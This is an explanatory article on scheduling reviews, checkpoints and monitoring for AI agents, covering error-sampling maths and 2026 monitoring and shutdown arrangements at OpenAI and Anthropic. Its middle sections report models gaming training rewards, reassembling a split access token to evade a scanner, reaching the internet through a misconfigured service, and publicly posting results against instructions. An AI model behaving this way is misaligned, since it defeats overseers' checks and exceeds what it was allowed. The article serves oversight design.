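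One-time sampling works well when a single fault produces many errors. The agent in the invoice case made 64 wrong entries, and a 10% sample would have had a 0.1% chance of missing all of them. On average, the first wrong entry in the sample would have been the tenth the agent made, about seven hours after the fault began if the agent made them at an even pace. But a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing a one-off error, such as a change to one supplier's bank details.

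### How often to save a copy and how many to keep

Operators of supercomputers face a similar choice. Their calculations can run for days, so the machine regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the program's state from which it can restart after a crash. J. W. Young published the standard formula for the interval in 1974, and J. T. Daly later refined it. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, give it as approximately

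T = √(2Cμ)

Here C is the time to save a checkpoint and μ is the average time between errors. This formula has the same form as the review formula because a crash also destroys half an interval of work on average.

When someone detects a silent error, the latest checkpoint may already contain it. Aupy and colleagues proved that slow detection doesn't change the best interval between checkpoints, although Lu, Zheng and Chien had earlier concluded that it calls for longer intervals. The best interval stays the same because the machine loses the time between an error's onset and its detection no matter how often it saves.

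Detection latency determines how many checkpoints to keep. Aupy and colleagues calculated this for a machine with an error every 8.8 hours, a mean detection latency of about 18 minutes and room for three checkpoints:

| Time to save a checkpoint | Interval | Computing time wasted | Chance that a ten-day job loses every clean checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 100 minutes | 23% | 1 in 2,617 |
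| 1 minute | Under 35 minutes | Under 10% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 minute | 111 minutes | 15% | 1 in 10,000 |

Faster saving made the shorter interval more efficient, but three checkpoints then covered less than two hours, so an operator who wants to save more often has to keep more copies. Keeping n copies covers at least n − 1 intervals. To cover 46 days, a firm needs 47 nightly snapshots or eight weekly ones. Aupy and colleagues suggest studying schemes that keep some older checkpoints in place of recent ones, much as Railway does with its weekly and monthly backups.

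Keeping several copies helps only if someone can tell which are clean. Verifying the state just before each save, and going back to the previous copy if the check fails, ensures that the newest copy is clean, provided the check catches every error.

The price is that the program has to repeat the whole interval after an error, since nobody notices anything until the check at the end. If checking takes V hours and saving takes C, the share of time lost is about (V + C)/T + T/μ, which is lowest at

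T = √((V + C)μ)

An agent that makes one error per 100 hours and takes 15 minutes to check and save its work should do so every five hours. Checking, saving and redoing work would then take about 10% of its time.

Saving and checking need not always happen together. When saving takes ten minutes and checking takes 20 seconds, Aupy and colleagues find it better to check several times between saves. When saving takes six seconds and checking takes 100, it is best to check only before every third save.

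In February 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of gaming its training rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behavior, and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn it again.

This theory fits agents less well than it fits supercomputers. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) notes that the Young/Daly formula assumes a constant time to save and a constant interval. The paper calls it an open question whether the formula holds for programs whose tasks vary as they run, and agents vary even more. Checks on an agent's work also miss errors, so a firm should keep some older copies even if it verifies each one. An agent that repeats five hours of work may also pay the same suppliers twice, whereas a supercomputer can safely repeat its arithmetic.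 The firm therefore has to check the agent's work before payments and messages go out, as well as before each save.

### Time to alert, decide and stop

Some agents can do so much damage that the best interval between checks is too short for people to keep up with. If an agent made one error per 10,000 hours but could do €10 million of damage an hour, a €50 review would be worth repeating every 19 minutes. AI companies therefore use other models to monitor their agents. How long an error lasts then depends on how quickly the monitor raises an alert, someone decides what to do, and the agent stops.

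According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's March 2026 monitor reviewed each session of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of completion and sent suspicious cases to people. AI News reports that it had reviewed tens of millions of runs in about five months. Because the monitor reviewed sessions only after they ended, an error one hour into a ten-hour session could go unreviewed for another nine and a half hours.

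By July, OpenAI had a monitor that could pause a running session and let the user resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this monitor reads the whole run so far. One model was trying to use an access token that a scanner kept blocking. It split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the complete token. Checking single actions more often would not have helped, because each looked acceptable on its own.

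In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a target of 30 minutes for sending an alert after the monitor detects concerning activity. A top-priority alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An undecided case therefore ends in a pause, whereas in June the on-call staff had let a run continue after an accurate alert. The limits don't cover the time before the monitor detects anything, which is the hardest part to measure.

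OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring before a person responds. Simple classifiers check every token, and only suspicious cases go on to models that need more computing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as generating the output it monitors.

Adding 20% to computing costs for monitoring is worthwhile if it saves enough human review. Suppose the agent in the earlier example uses €10 of computing an hour, so monitoring adds €2, and the monitor catches 90% of errors immediately. The remaining errors occur once per 1,000 hours, so the best interval between human reviews lengthens from seven hours to 22. The total cost falls from about €14 to €6.50 an hour. This assumes that people can see the errors the monitor missed and that false alarms cost nothing.

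On September 20, OpenAI quickly detected a problem with an agent in training but took much longer to stop it. The agent had used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The agent still ran for 2.5 hours, according to the headline of *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). Most of that time passed after the person had started investigating, so an instant alert would have saved at most 15 minutes.

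In November, OpenAI described a central system that can stop any model in its research clusters. *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a model and the end of its output. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay occurs because the servers store each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again, and that OpenAI is working to remove the delay. The system cuts off the model itself, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. It also halts output if Control Room fails.

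Control Room would have made a large difference in September if staff spent those two hours shutting down programs, but little if they spent them deciding whether to do so. OpenAI has also removed that decision in one important case. Under the rules in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a job stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Even 35 seconds is too long for some errors, since the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. Anthropic has built a classifier for its tests that acts before a tool call runs. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier covers a narrow set of errors, and a false alarm ends a task unnecessarily, but the agent does not continue while a person investigates.

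| Arrangement in 2026 | Alert | Decision | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding monitor, March | Within 30 minutes of the session's end | People investigate afterward | The session is already over |
| OpenAI's rules, August | Target of 30 minutes after the system picks up the activity | 30 minutes, then a pause is expected | After the decision |
| OpenAI's incident, September | Within 15 minutes | A person starts looking 3 minutes later | After 2.5 hours |
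| OpenAI's Control Room, November | Comes from separate monitors | Comes before the 35 seconds begin | Within 35 seconds |
| Anthropic's classifier, August | Before the tool call runs | Automatic | Before the tool call runs |

Stopping an agent quickly does not undo what it has already released outside the company. During an internal test, an OpenAI model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and then posted its results on a public GitHub page, although its instructions were to post them only on Slack. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several other researchers had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

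### Unknown rates, tired reviewers and clustered errors

An operator rarely knows λ or k, but a poor estimate does limited harm because the best interval depends on the square root of their product. An estimate of the product that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two and raises the cost by 25%. If a firm knows only that its agent makes between one error per ten hours and one per 1,000, planning for one per 100 makes its cost at most 74% higher than it would be with perfect knowledge. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* also derives a schedule that limits the worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown.

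A clean record is weak evidence of a low error rate. If reviewers find no errors in 300 hours of work, the true rate could still be as high as one per 100 hours at the 95% confidence level, even if they would have noticed every error. The damage rate k is harder to estimate, particularly if damage grows faster than linearly. In that case, the firm should review more often than the formula suggests.

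Reviewers also get tired, so more frequent reviews can leave errors undetected for longer. In a made-up example, a reviewer finds 90% of errors when checking every seven hours, but only 50% when checking every three and a half. An error then lasts an average of 4.3 hours under the slower schedule and 5.3 hours under the faster one, which also requires twice as many reviews. There is little direct evidence on fatigue among people who review agents.

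There is better evidence that review can fall behind. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its staff and automatic checks could vet them. It froze changes for about a month in April, flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put them back only after repairs. Slowing the agent or process that produces the work is sometimes the only way to keep to the review interval. A firm can also reduce the number of alerts people must judge, as OpenAI did when it tuned its July monitor to interrupt users less often.

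Errors tend to cluster, for instance after a model update or a change in a supplier's template. Clustering does not change the best fixed interval between reviews, because the average damage depends only on the average number of errors. But a firm that can predict the clusters can lower its costs by varying the interval. Suppose the periods after updates make up 10% of the time and have 6.4 errors per 100 hours, while the remaining time has 0.4 per 100 hours, so the average is still one per 100. Reviewing every 2.8 hours during the periods after updates and every 11 hours at other times would reduce the total cost from about €14.10 to €11.60 an hour.

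Errors from one fault should count as a single error in λ, and k should cover all the damage the fault does per hour. The firm in the invoice case would then schedule regular reviews by how often new faults appear, and add a check whenever a supplier changes its template.
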